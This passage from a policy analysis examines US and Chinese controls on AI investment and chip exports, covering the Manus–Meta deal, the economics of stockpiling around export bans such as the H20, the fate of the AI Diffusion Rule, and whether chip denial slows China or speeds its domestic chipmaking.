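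Dropping the thresholds would mean treating very different companies alike. For example, a company in Hangzhou that sells bookkeeping software might add an agent that runs on another company's model. The current rule probably wouldn't cover the software company, because it hasn't designed or substantially changed the model. Under the proposal it would count as an AI developer, since it "enhances or extends the capability" of a model. American funds would be barred from investing in it, just as they would be barred from investing in a company that designs AI for missiles. Holland & Knight expects the ban to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product. The only express exemption is for companies that use off-the-shelf AI strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes.

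The Treasury has asked for alternatives that would serve the same policy goal, so the final rule may be narrower. For example, the rule could keep the notice category for companies that only build applications. The Treasury would then learn more about these investments than under a ban, because investors could still make them and would have to report them.

The Treasury also wants to cover more companies outside China. A company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person could direct its management by any means, even with a small shareholding, or if it did its main business in China. In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Rhodium Group says the second change is probably a response to Manus.

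American executives at foreign companies would have to report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, partly because European competitors could otherwise invest where American companies couldn't.

### CFIUS and the Cerebras investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investment in American businesses. It can clear a deal, attach conditions or seek to have it blocked. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that a 2018 law extended its reach to some investments that don't give the buyer control, if the business has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

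A CFIUS review delayed the stock market listing of Cerebras, a Californian designer of AI chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had agreed to buy shares in Cerebras, and G42's past ties to Chinese companies raised concern that American technology could reach China. The two companies notified CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. They argued that this change put the deal outside the committee's jurisdiction. In March 2025, six months after filing publicly for its listing, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

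Taking away G42's votes limited its formal power, but G42 still had influence as a customer because it had provided 87 percent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. CFIUS reviews investments, so it was poorly placed to deal with Cerebras's dependence on a customer. The Commerce Department could separately control the systems that Cerebras shipped to the Gulf through export licences.

### How Manus moved to Singapore

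Butterfly Effect, a Chinese start-up founded in 2022, launched the Manus agent in March 2025. The agent browses the internet, writes reports and carries out other tasks. Tencent and the investment firm HSG were early backers. In spring 2025, Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round.

The Treasury reportedly contacted Benchmark about the investment within weeks, according to Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025). Manus was then in Beijing. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. But the current rule depends on what an investor knew when it bought its shares, so a later move shouldn't have mattered.

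The stronger defence was probably that Manus had not "developed" an AI system in the rule's sense. A company that builds on another developer's model falls under the current rule only if it does design work on that model or substantially modifies it. Much of Manus's value reportedly lay in the system around the models, including how it coordinated several of them. A company could therefore make a very capable agent without falling under the rule. The proposed wording on extending a model's capability would close this gap.

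In summer 2025 Manus closed its offices in China, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, where its parent re-incorporated. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says the move let Manus bypass American investment restrictions. Relocating alone could not have achieved this if Chinese citizens and funds still held at least half of the company.

Accounts differ on what Manus left in China when it moved. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) describes the Beijing and Wuhan offices as ones Manus had before the move. International Business Times UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, citing the New York Times, says the development teams were still in those cities when Meta bought the company. The difference affects the strength of China's claim to review the deal.

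### China's review of the Meta deal

China's security review covers direct and indirect foreign investment in the country. Investors must file before completing a deal if they would gain control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, leads the process with MOFCOM. The three stages can take 15, 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the third stage.

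An investor can have "control" with much less than a majority stake. Zhou explains that an investor has control if it can materially influence the company's decisions on business, staff, finance or technology. The reviewers can also reverse a deal that has already closed.

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025. In January Chinese officials said they would examine whether the deal complied with rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data leaving the country, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In March they barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*.

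On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the one-line statement did not name Meta. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. This wording let the NDRC avoid explaining how a Singapore company could be a Chinese business.

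According to Zhou, Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business and not only where it is based. Chinese engineers had built much of the technology in China, and regulators may also have worried about Chinese data and the loss of skilled staff. These are reasonable grounds for controlling technology that is still in China or that left without a required licence. Control is harder to justify if Manus had lawfully moved its technology before Meta made an offer. The NDRC gave no reasons in its order, so the order didn't settle whether Manus had done so.

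A person briefed on China's decision to block Meta's acquisition of Manus told the Financial Times that it was meant to deter similar deals and build leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

The travel ban probably did more than the legal argument to make the order effective, because Chinese regulators had little direct power over a company in Singapore but could keep its founders in China.

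### How Meta gave Manus back

By the time of the order, Meta had already put Manus technology into some of its products. Meta could sell Manus to a new buyer or return it to its former investors. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back by 12 August.

The data also had to be separated. On 11 August Manus warned that it would delete data that certain users had generated since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase. It gave those users until 23 August to back up the data, which they could restore later. Manus formally resumed independent operations under its founders in the autumn, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*.

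The buyback returned Manus, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned from working with its team for months. China could have prevented that only by stopping the deal before it closed.

Meta's purchase would have made Manus wholly American-owned, and American law would probably have allowed it. The outbound rule exempts an American buyer that acquires every Chinese-held share and leaves the company outside Chinese control. The US government questioned a different deal, which would have left Manus partly Chinese-owned. China's government blocked Meta's purchase.

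### China's other restrictions on ownership and investment

Beijing has since made similar sales harder. The registration duty in Announcement 48 also applies when a foreign owner takes control of listed technology, so such a takeover counts as a technology export even if the engineers, servers and source code stay where they are.

China has also reportedly required government approval before American investors can put money into leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. International Business Times UK also reports that regulators were moving to restrict Hong Kong listings by Chinese companies with offshore parents, a common way to raise foreign capital.

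China was also building up its restrictions on outbound investment in 2026, according to Rhodium Group. These could affect Tarn's parent if it wanted to invest more in Singapore, even if no American investor was involved.

### Testing the rules on three deals

Suppose a Californian fund wants to buy a fifth of Tarn's shares. The current American rule covers share purchases of any size unless an exception applies. The fund must file a notice if Tarn has trained its coding assistant with 5 × 10^23 operations, and can't invest if Tarn has used 2 × 10^25. Under the proposed rule, the fund couldn't invest in either case. A fifth of the shares could also give the fund control under Chinese rules if the stake came with a veto over Tarn's technology plans, so Tarn's parent would have to consider a filing in Beijing.

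The fund could lend Tarn $5 million instead, with the right to convert the loan into shares. The American rule treats this right as an investment from the start, then applies the test again when the fund converts, because it treats the conversion as a second transaction. If Tarn had trained only a small model when it took the loan, the fund might not need to file a notice. If Tarn trained a model with more than 10^25 operations two years later, the fund could no longer convert the loan. The fund should therefore insist on a right to cash repayment when it makes the loan.

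The rule does not cover an ordinary loan with interest unless the loan gives the lender a share of profits, a board seat or similar rights. A lender can accept shares as collateral, but taking possession of them after a default may count as buying them.

In the last case, a Chinese engineer moves to Singapore and founds a company there, in which she holds 60 percent of the shares. The current American rule treats the company as Chinese because she is still a Chinese citizen and owns more than half of it. The company would no longer count as Chinese if she became a permanent resident of the United States, or if new investors reduced her share to 40 percent and no other Chinese shareholders brought total Chinese ownership back to half. Permanent residency in Singapore would not change the company's status.

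Under the proposed rule, reducing her share might not be enough, because the company would still count as Chinese if she could direct its management as chief executive. China's claim would depend more on where she developed the technology. If she had started from scratch in Singapore, China would find it hard to justify a review like the one of Manus. If she had brought over code and a team from Beijing, both governments could treat the company as Chinese. The United States could then keep American investors out, and China could stop her from selling the company to them.

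### How investors and founders adapted

Some investors separated their Chinese and American businesses. HSG was the Chinese arm of the American venture capital firm Sequoia until the two split amid scrutiny from the House Select Committee on China. A separate fund can keep investing in Chinese AI if no American company controls it. But the rule can still cover Americans who invest in foreign funds, and the fund's American executives must not direct deals that would be banned for an American company.

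Founders who want American money have a reason to leave China as early as possible, before they raise it. Doing so leaves less technology in China for Beijing to claim and gives the company time to hire abroad. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, drew a harsher lesson from Manus, that "if you start in China, you stay in China". That overstates it, since the case shows only what can happen to a prominent company that sells to a large American one. A small company that moves early and never seeks an American buyer may attract no attention.

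Other founders may turn down American investors so they can still sell to a Chinese buyer or list in China. The reported approval requirement gives the most prominent companies less choice, because American investors can no longer promise to close a deal quickly.

The rules also give both sides reasons to change their contracts. American investors can ask a start-up to state how much compute it has used and whom it intends to serve. The Treasury considers such statements when it judges whether an investor made a reasonable inquiry. Investors in private funds can ask the fund to promise not to put their money into covered deals. For takeovers, Zhou advises companies to assess before signing whether they need to make a Chinese security filing. Meta's experience suggests that buyers should also wait until the review is over before combining the two companies' technology.

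### Has American investment in Chinese AI fallen?

American venture capital investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to the data company PitchBook. These figures cover all sectors, and the fall came at least two years before the outbound rule took effect. Beijing's crackdown on internet companies, its pandemic lockdowns and rising interest rates are more likely causes. Some investors may have pulled back early because they expected restrictions, but the totals don't show how much of the fall this explains.

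The best official figure since then is the roughly 100 notices on chip and AI investments that the U.S. Treasury received in the programme's first 21 months, or about five a month. Some legal investment therefore continued, but the figure leaves out deals that investors abandoned or failed to report, and there is no comparable count from before the rule. Now that Beijing is also limiting American investment, a further fall would be even harder to attribute to the U.S. rule.

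Manus had little trouble replacing American money. After separating from Meta, it raised more than $500 million, nearly seven times the Benchmark round. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* reports that the Chinese investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the deal, and that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part. Bloomberg had reported that the round could value Manus at $4 billion, about twice what Meta paid. But Manus was already famous. A little-known start-up gains more from a prominent American investor's contacts and reputation, so it would probably lose more from a ban.

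## Timing: warning, delay and sudden tightening

A government that announces a restriction early gives companies time to adapt, but it also gives their customers time to buy what it is about to restrict. The Treasury's proposed ban on investment in Chinese AI developers is not yet in force, so an American fund still has time to close a deal that currently requires only a notice. The US government gave Nvidia no warning when it stopped the company's H20 sales to China in April 2025.

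### The dates that matter

Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur ordered AI servers from a dealer in Texas in autumn 2026, while BIS was preparing to require licences for Malaysia. Several dates would affect the order:

- The leak is the first news of a rule before the agency releases it. American agencies partly leak their own rules, because the White House budget office announces which ones it is reviewing. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS submitted a rule on AI exports on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.
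- The announcement is the release of the text. BIS announced the November 2026 rule on the 15th and filed it for public inspection on the 16th.
- The effective date is the day the rule becomes law, in this case 19 November.
- The compliance date is a later day from which companies have to obey some or all of the rule. Miller & Chevalier (2026) describe a BIS rule on chip designers and packaging companies that took effect at once but allowed two more weeks for certain duties.

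BIS's November rule has a savings clause for shipments that were already on their way on 19 November. WilmerHale explains that these can proceed under the old rules if they are completed within 30 days. The bank would get its servers if the dealer had put them on a plane by the 19th, but would need a licence if they were still in the warehouse. It could keep using any servers it installed in 2025.

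### When it pays to buy early

Suppose Tarn's parent will need a chip in a year and can buy it now or wait. Let c be the chip's price, V its value to the buyer, and p the chance that a government bans the sale within the year. Let h be the cost of holding the chip for a year, as a share of its price, covering interest, storage and ageing.

Buying now costs hc more than waiting. But if the buyer waits and the ban comes, it loses V − c, the gain it would have made from the chip. Buying early therefore pays when:

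p(V − c) > hc

With a price of $30,000, a value of $90,000 and a holding cost of 35 percent, this becomes p × $60,000 > $10,500. Buying early pays if the chance of a ban is above 17.5 percent.

A holding cost of 35 percent is high for most goods but realistic for AI chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found that chips double in speed every 1.43 years. If chip prices stay the same, the cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 38 percent a year.

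The threshold depends on the holding cost and on how much more the chip is worth than its price:

| Value as a multiple of price | Holding cost 20% | Holding cost 35% | Holding cost 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 5% | 8.75% | 12.5% |

If a government announces a ban in advance and buyers believe it, p rises to nearly 1. Almost every buyer in the table then wants to buy at once, limited only by money and supply. Analysts cited in Fortune (2025) estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024. At that rate, it would ship about 82,000 chips during 30 days' notice and about 330,000 during 120 days' notice, plus whatever it had in stock.

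A ban without notice gives nobody time to react, but buyers take it into account the next time. The US government stopped unlicensed sales of the best products Nvidia sold in China in August 2022, October 2023 and April 2025. Two more bans in the 31 months after the first is a rate of about 0.76 a year. If a buyer expected that rate to continue, the chance of another ban within a year would be 1 − e^(−0.76), or about 53 percent. Two events are too few for a reliable forecast, but a rough estimate is enough here because 53 percent is far above the 17.5 percent threshold for stockpiling. The buyer would have reason to stockpile every new chip that Nvidia made for China, even without any warning from officials.

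The formula assumes that a buyer who waits too long gets nothing. If Tarn's parent could rent the same computing abroad for $45,000, being unable to buy a $30,000 chip would cost it only $15,000. Buying early would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a ban were above 70 percent. The November 2026 rule blocks much of this renting, so it probably gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to stockpile the chips they may still buy.

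### The 2022 and 2023 chip rules

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first public chip rule, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Nvidia warned it might lose $400 million in revenue that quarter.

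Within a week the government gave Nvidia more time for some of its own operations. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reports that the company could export what it needed to finish developing the H100. It could also support American A100 customers until 1 March 2023 and handle orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. Nvidia mentioned no licence for Chinese customers. This kind of grace period protects a supplier's production without letting the restricted buyers stock up.

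The rule BIS released on 17 October 2023 set 17 November as the effective date for its new limits, which would have given Chinese buyers a month to take delivery of A800s and H800s. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the new limits already applied to data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

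The warning period for those chips fell from 31 days to six. The notice did not cover gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which Nvidia (2023) had listed among the products under the new limits. Officials were probably trying to prevent a last-minute rush for the chips that mattered most.

OODA Loop reported that Nvidia expected no meaningful short-term effect on its results because worldwide demand for its chips was so strong. The A100, H100 and L40S were ordinary products that it could sell to other customers.

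DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, began building a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, a year before the first controls. The fund wanted computing power for trading and had reasons to buy chips whatever Washington did, so the purchase is weak evidence of buying ahead of a ban. It is better evidence that buying early can help, because the chips let DeepSeek keep training in China when its rivals moved their training abroad.

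### Memory and chipmaking tools

Chinese purchases of chipmaking tools also rose before restrictions. China's share of ASML's system sales went from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, as a Dutch licence requirement came into force. It was 49 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2024 and fell to 27 percent in the fourth quarter. The Dutch government let ASML keep shipping some restricted machines under existing licences until the end of December 2023. That month, Chinese customs recorded about $1.1 billion of lithography imports from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

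ASML gave a different explanation, that it was filling earlier orders from Chinese chipmakers while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Both explanations can be true, since a deadline gives customers a good reason to insist on delivery of machines they have already ordered. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and smaller Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory in expectation of American controls. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but it gave companies until 31 December to comply with the memory controls. Buyers therefore had nearly four months of warning from news reports, then about four more weeks to take delivery.

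### The H20 requirement

The H20 is the best-documented case of stockpiling. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 in case Washington blocked exports of the chip, according to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked Nvidia for about 1 million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. One of the newspaper's sources valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

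Stockpiling was only part of this. DeepSeek's models became popular in January, and Fortune reported that Reuters sources in February attributed the surge in H20 orders to companies that wanted to run them. But the three companies had begun preparing before that, and a request for a year's supply within a few months suggests they also expected a ban.

The government acted on 9 April. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later they said the licence requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia (2025) reported these consequences:

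| Effect on the H20 business | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales from 27 January to 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| Sales that Nvidia could not ship by 27 April | $2.5 billion |
| Expected loss of sales in the following quarter | $8.0 billion |
| Charge for stock and purchase commitments | $4.5 billion |

The first three amounts add up to $15.1 billion, close to Liu's figure for orders. The charge is a separate kind of loss and covers chips and materials that Nvidia had bought or promised to buy. Nvidia had first warned that the charge could be as much as $5.5 billion, the figure that ITIF cited.

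Nvidia sold about $12 billion of H20s in 2024, at about $12,000 each. At that price, the $4.6 billion would have bought about 380,000 chips. Nvidia sold them in a little over ten weeks, at almost twice its average pace in 2024. The rush therefore partly succeeded, although the three companies received far fewer chips than they wanted.

Nvidia lost so much because it had made the H20 for a single market. On its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia said that the chip had no market outside China and that the government had allowed no grace period to sell existing inventory. In 2023 it could send H100s to other customers, but few American companies would want an H20. A company that designs chips to fit an export limit takes this risk with each new one. When a ban seems likely, buyers want more chips, but the seller has a reason to keep fewer in stock or ask for payment in advance.

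The government began to relent that summer. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, and Nvidia never recovered most of the lost sales.

### ByteDance and the risk from Beijing

ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, partly because it feared that Washington would cut off supply. That November, Chinese regulators barred it from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to reporting by The Information cited in Asia Financial.

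So a Chinese buyer has two governments to worry about. Let q be the chance that Beijing makes the chips unusable, and suppose the buyer can't resell them. Buying early then pays when:

p(1 − q)(V − c) > (h + q)c

The factor 1 − q appears because failing to buy a chip is a loss only if the buyer could have used it. The added q on the right is the risk of paying for a chip and being unable to use it. With the earlier figures and a 20 percent chance of a Chinese ban, the threshold for p rises from 17.5 percent to about 34 percent.

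This overstates ByteDance's risk, because the reported ban covered only new data centres, and the company could presumably still use its chips in older ones. But it shows that Beijing can discourage firms from stockpiling American chips without blocking purchases.

Companies that stockpile chips can also lose out if the US government relaxes its rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its licensing policy for the H200, effective on publication. Companies that had rushed to buy H20s a year earlier could now apply for a chip with more than six times the arithmetic performance.

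### Three days, 30 days and 90 days

The remote-access rule of November 2026 took effect three days after BIS filed it, too little time to order and ship many servers. But it was hardly a surprise. The National Law Review calls it "long-awaited", and Chinese developers had been hurrying to secure foreign capacity before it came out.

Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises counting from publication, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027. The operator must have the licence by then, and a pending application isn't enough.

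A tenant can't save rented computing time for later, but it can keep the models it trains. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, enough to train a strong model. A tenant that expects BIS to refuse its operator a licence therefore has reason to train as much as it can before mid-February. The grace period protects operators from a sudden loss of business, but it also allows one more season of large training runs.

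The rule may also mislead operators that serve recommender systems. Its text exempts them, but Katten notes that BIS's introduction lets them continue for 90 days before they need a licence. An operator that relied on the exemption could lack the licence it needs on 18 February.

### The life of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. BIS issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration, and it took effect on 13 January 2025, with a compliance date of 15 May for most duties and 15 January 2026 for the rest, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). By the model above, companies that expected to need a licence had four months to buy chips without one, and any that did so paid to avoid a restriction that was not enforced.

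Two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters couldn't tell from the announcement whether the rule still existed, because the department had "announced" a rescission according to the web version and "initiated" one according to the PDF. The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the department had only begun to repeal it. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft rule that was supposed to rescind parts of the original and set up a simpler system for exporting American AI. BIS withdrew the draft in March without issuing it.

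Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked GAO whether the department could drop the Diffusion Rule by promising not to enforce it. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. If that promise was itself a rule, the department should have sent it to Congress.

The department's two main arguments were that the announcement was only an early step towards repeal, and that it merely told the public how officials would use their enforcement discretion. GAO accepted the first argument for the planned repeal but not for the decision to stop enforcement, which was complete and applied to everyone.

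GAO also rejected the comparison with ordinary enforcement priorities. It noted that when the Education Department eased student loan penalties for 12 months, borrowers still owed their payments and interest still accrued, whereas the Commerce Department had suspended all the licensing and reporting duties. The department had also told GAO that the suspension would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO therefore concluded on 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and could not take effect until the department had sent it to Congress.

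The decision changed little in practice, because GAO can't make BIS enforce anything. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) write in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that it "compounded the confusion" among exporters. The regulation required a licence, but the department had promised not to enforce it, and GAO considered that promise defective.

BIS issued its guidance on the older ultimate-parent test 19 days later. Greenberg Traurig concluded from the guidance that the enforcement pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. A dealer who had sold H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, believing that BIS had suspended all the rules on such sales, had probably broken the law.

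The November 2026 rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some of it, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Companies that had planned for complete repeal therefore also misjudged the outcome.

This uncertainty affects companies unevenly. A large chip designer can pay lawyers to follow each step and ask officials what they mean. A small reseller will probably either stop selling to any customer it has doubts about or assume that an unenforced rule doesn't matter. BIS wants neither response, because the first reduces lawful American sales and the second increases diversion.

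### The case for surprise

The argument for imposing a ban without warning is that it does little good if buyers can stock up first. The H20 gives a rough measure of how much they could buy. By Nvidia's figures, the sudden licence requirement prevented about $10.5 billion of sales by late July 2025, or 875,000 chips at $12,000 each. Together, those chips would have matched the arithmetic performance of about 130,000 H100s. With 90 days' notice, Nvidia could have delivered most of the H20s.

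Surprise restrictions work less well each time they are used. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for the H20 ban months in advance because they had already seen two earlier bans. Officials also struggle to keep plans secret when several agencies, foreign governments and the companies that make the product are involved. Without public comments, they are more likely to make mistakes, such as the confusion over recommender systems, which an outside lawyer would have found quickly.

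The supplier bears much of the cost of a restriction, even if it has followed every rule. That might be acceptable if the restriction lasts and achieves its purpose, but it is harder to defend when the government changes its mind within months, as it did with the H20, or within 18 days, as it did with its order to Anthropic.

### The case for predictability

Companies that know the rules in advance can design products, sign leases and train staff without paying for precautions they turn out not to need. Predictability also removes the reason to stockpile. If BIS could credibly promise that a chip would stay legal for two years, buyers would consider a ban very unlikely and buy only what they needed.

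But the promise would be hard to believe. Nvidia told investors that it had sold the H20 with the previous administration's approval, but that approval didn't bind the next one. The Diffusion Rule had a published timetable, and the new administration dropped the rule two days before its main compliance date.

A stable rule can also reduce stockpiling while letting Chinese companies acquire more chips overall. Suppose they would buy 1 million H20s a year under a stable rule, for a total of 3 million after three years. If they feared a ban, they might buy 1.5 million in the first year and then lose access, ending up with half as many. A government that wants to limit the total should therefore care more about how long sales continue than about the initial rush. The stable rule would be better for a government that mainly wants to protect its own companies' revenue.

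A government can also announce the date a restriction will start and limit purchases until then. The cap in the January 2026 policy has a similar effect, since a company that fears a future ban can't buy unlimited H200s. BIS could require licences from the day it announces a plan and approve only a buyer's usual volume until the final rule takes effect. China's interim registration of AI exports is a milder measure that records exports during the waiting period without limiting them.

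### The case for acting before control is lost

Some restrictions are useful only while there is still something to control. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments that later decide they must restrain AI development could find themselves unable to. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on an international agreement that would forbid training above a set amount of compute and keep large groups of chips in monitored data centres.

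He sorts the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could recover from poor enforcement or a refusal to allow inspections. They would find it difficult to locate chips that had already spread widely, and almost impossible to undo advances in training methods or recall a dangerous model after release. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so it is much easier to stop a dangerous model's training than its use.

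Barnett also argues that nobody will be able to identify the point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early and cautiously. His proposals include tracking chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated and steering small buyers towards cloud services.

The timing is uncertain because the estimates he cites for progress in training methods range from a threefold to a sixtyfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Two years from now, matching a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would take 757 H100s, the most the rental limit allows, about 14 months at the slow rate or about 26 hours at the fast rate. So a compute threshold might remain useful for years or become nearly useless before a government finished writing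 the rule.

A government that acts early makes much the same bet as the chip buyer, accepting a modest, certain loss now to avoid losing something valuable later. But the buyer can estimate the chance of a ban from past bans, while governments have no record of lost control over AI from which to estimate p. The argument can therefore justify acting early at almost any time, including many years too soon. Someone who thinks catastrophic risks from AI are remote will also put a low value on the ability to restrain it.

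Early action can cause the problem it is meant to prevent. Barnett warns that states expecting a global ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and hidden government stockpiles would be harder to find than those of ByteDance or Tencent. This is a reason to start with measures that don't threaten anyone's supply, such as recording where new chips go.

His argument supports some export controls better than others. Chip tracking and limits on chipmaking tools would help preserve the option he describes. It is less clear that the November 2026 rule would help, because it discourages renting chips in large, visible data centres, which he recommends as a way to keep hardware easy to track. His plan also needs the United States and China to trust each other enough to accept each other's inspections, and sudden bans on the other side's companies probably make that trust harder to build.

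## Do chip restrictions slow the restricted side or speed its independence?

Restricting a rival early makes sense only if the restriction holds the rival back. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told investors in November 2026 that the new American rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China". According to CNA, he added that in the longer run all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips, and that the domestic industry was progressing very fast. American supporters of chip controls emphasise the setback, while critics emphasise the growth of China's own chipmakers.

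### The denial argument and the dependence argument

The argument for denying China advanced chips has four premises:

1. Leading AI models need a great deal of compute.
2. China can't get enough compute without American chips.
3. Better training methods and copying can't fully make up for the shortage.
4. The lead that this gives the United States is worth what it costs.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, called compute America's main advantage, according to Patria.cz's *Vítězství pro Nvidii*. The article also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that H200 exports could cut the American lead over China in AI compute from about tenfold to at most fivefold. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei of Anthropic, who wants the lead to be "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need"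 to slow AI development safely.

The argument for selling China chips also has four premises:

1. Chinese companies would keep buying American chips if they could.
2. When they can't, their money and engineering effort go to Chinese chipmakers.
3. These customers help Chinese chipmakers catch up sooner.
4. The United States is better off if China depends on American chips than if it has less compute but makes its own.

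According to Exame's *Como Huang convenceu Trump a liberar as vendas da Nvidia* (2025), Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in 2025 that a ban would only speed up China's chip industry, while Nvidia's presence would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from the same year, complained that through its restrictions "America was surrendering control to Beijing". Its main evidence was that a strong Chinese model ran on only eight Nvidia H20 chips. That shows how little hardware one copy of a finished model needs, but not how many chips the developer used to train it.

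The dependence argument supports selling China finished chips, but not the memory, tools or factory services it needs to make its own chips. A government could accept the argument, sell China H200s and still restrict chipmaking tools, which is roughly what the United States did for most of 2026.

### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. People familiar with its plans expect it to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. About half will be the new Ascend 950. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

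These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. UDN reports that Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. CNAS forecast that all Chinese factories together would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Even if Huawei alone produced that much, its 1.5 million chips would each equal about a quarter of an H200 on average. The research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14 percent as much AI compute as the United States in 2025, and expects China to still be far behind in 2030.

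Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is more optimistic. He told investors that Chinese chips are only two years behind American ones, and that the hardware and software work well enough. He sees production capacity as the one serious problem, and expects it to limit supply through 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that the software took time to get right. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that the company delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use. By April 2026 DeepSeek had worked with Huawei to optimise its V4 model for Ascend chips, and it now plans to install at least 160,000 of them in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba and Meituan have begun training some models entirely on Chinese chips. But Inc. Russia reported in September that leading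 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still trained their models on Nvidia chips and used domestic chips mainly to run finished models.

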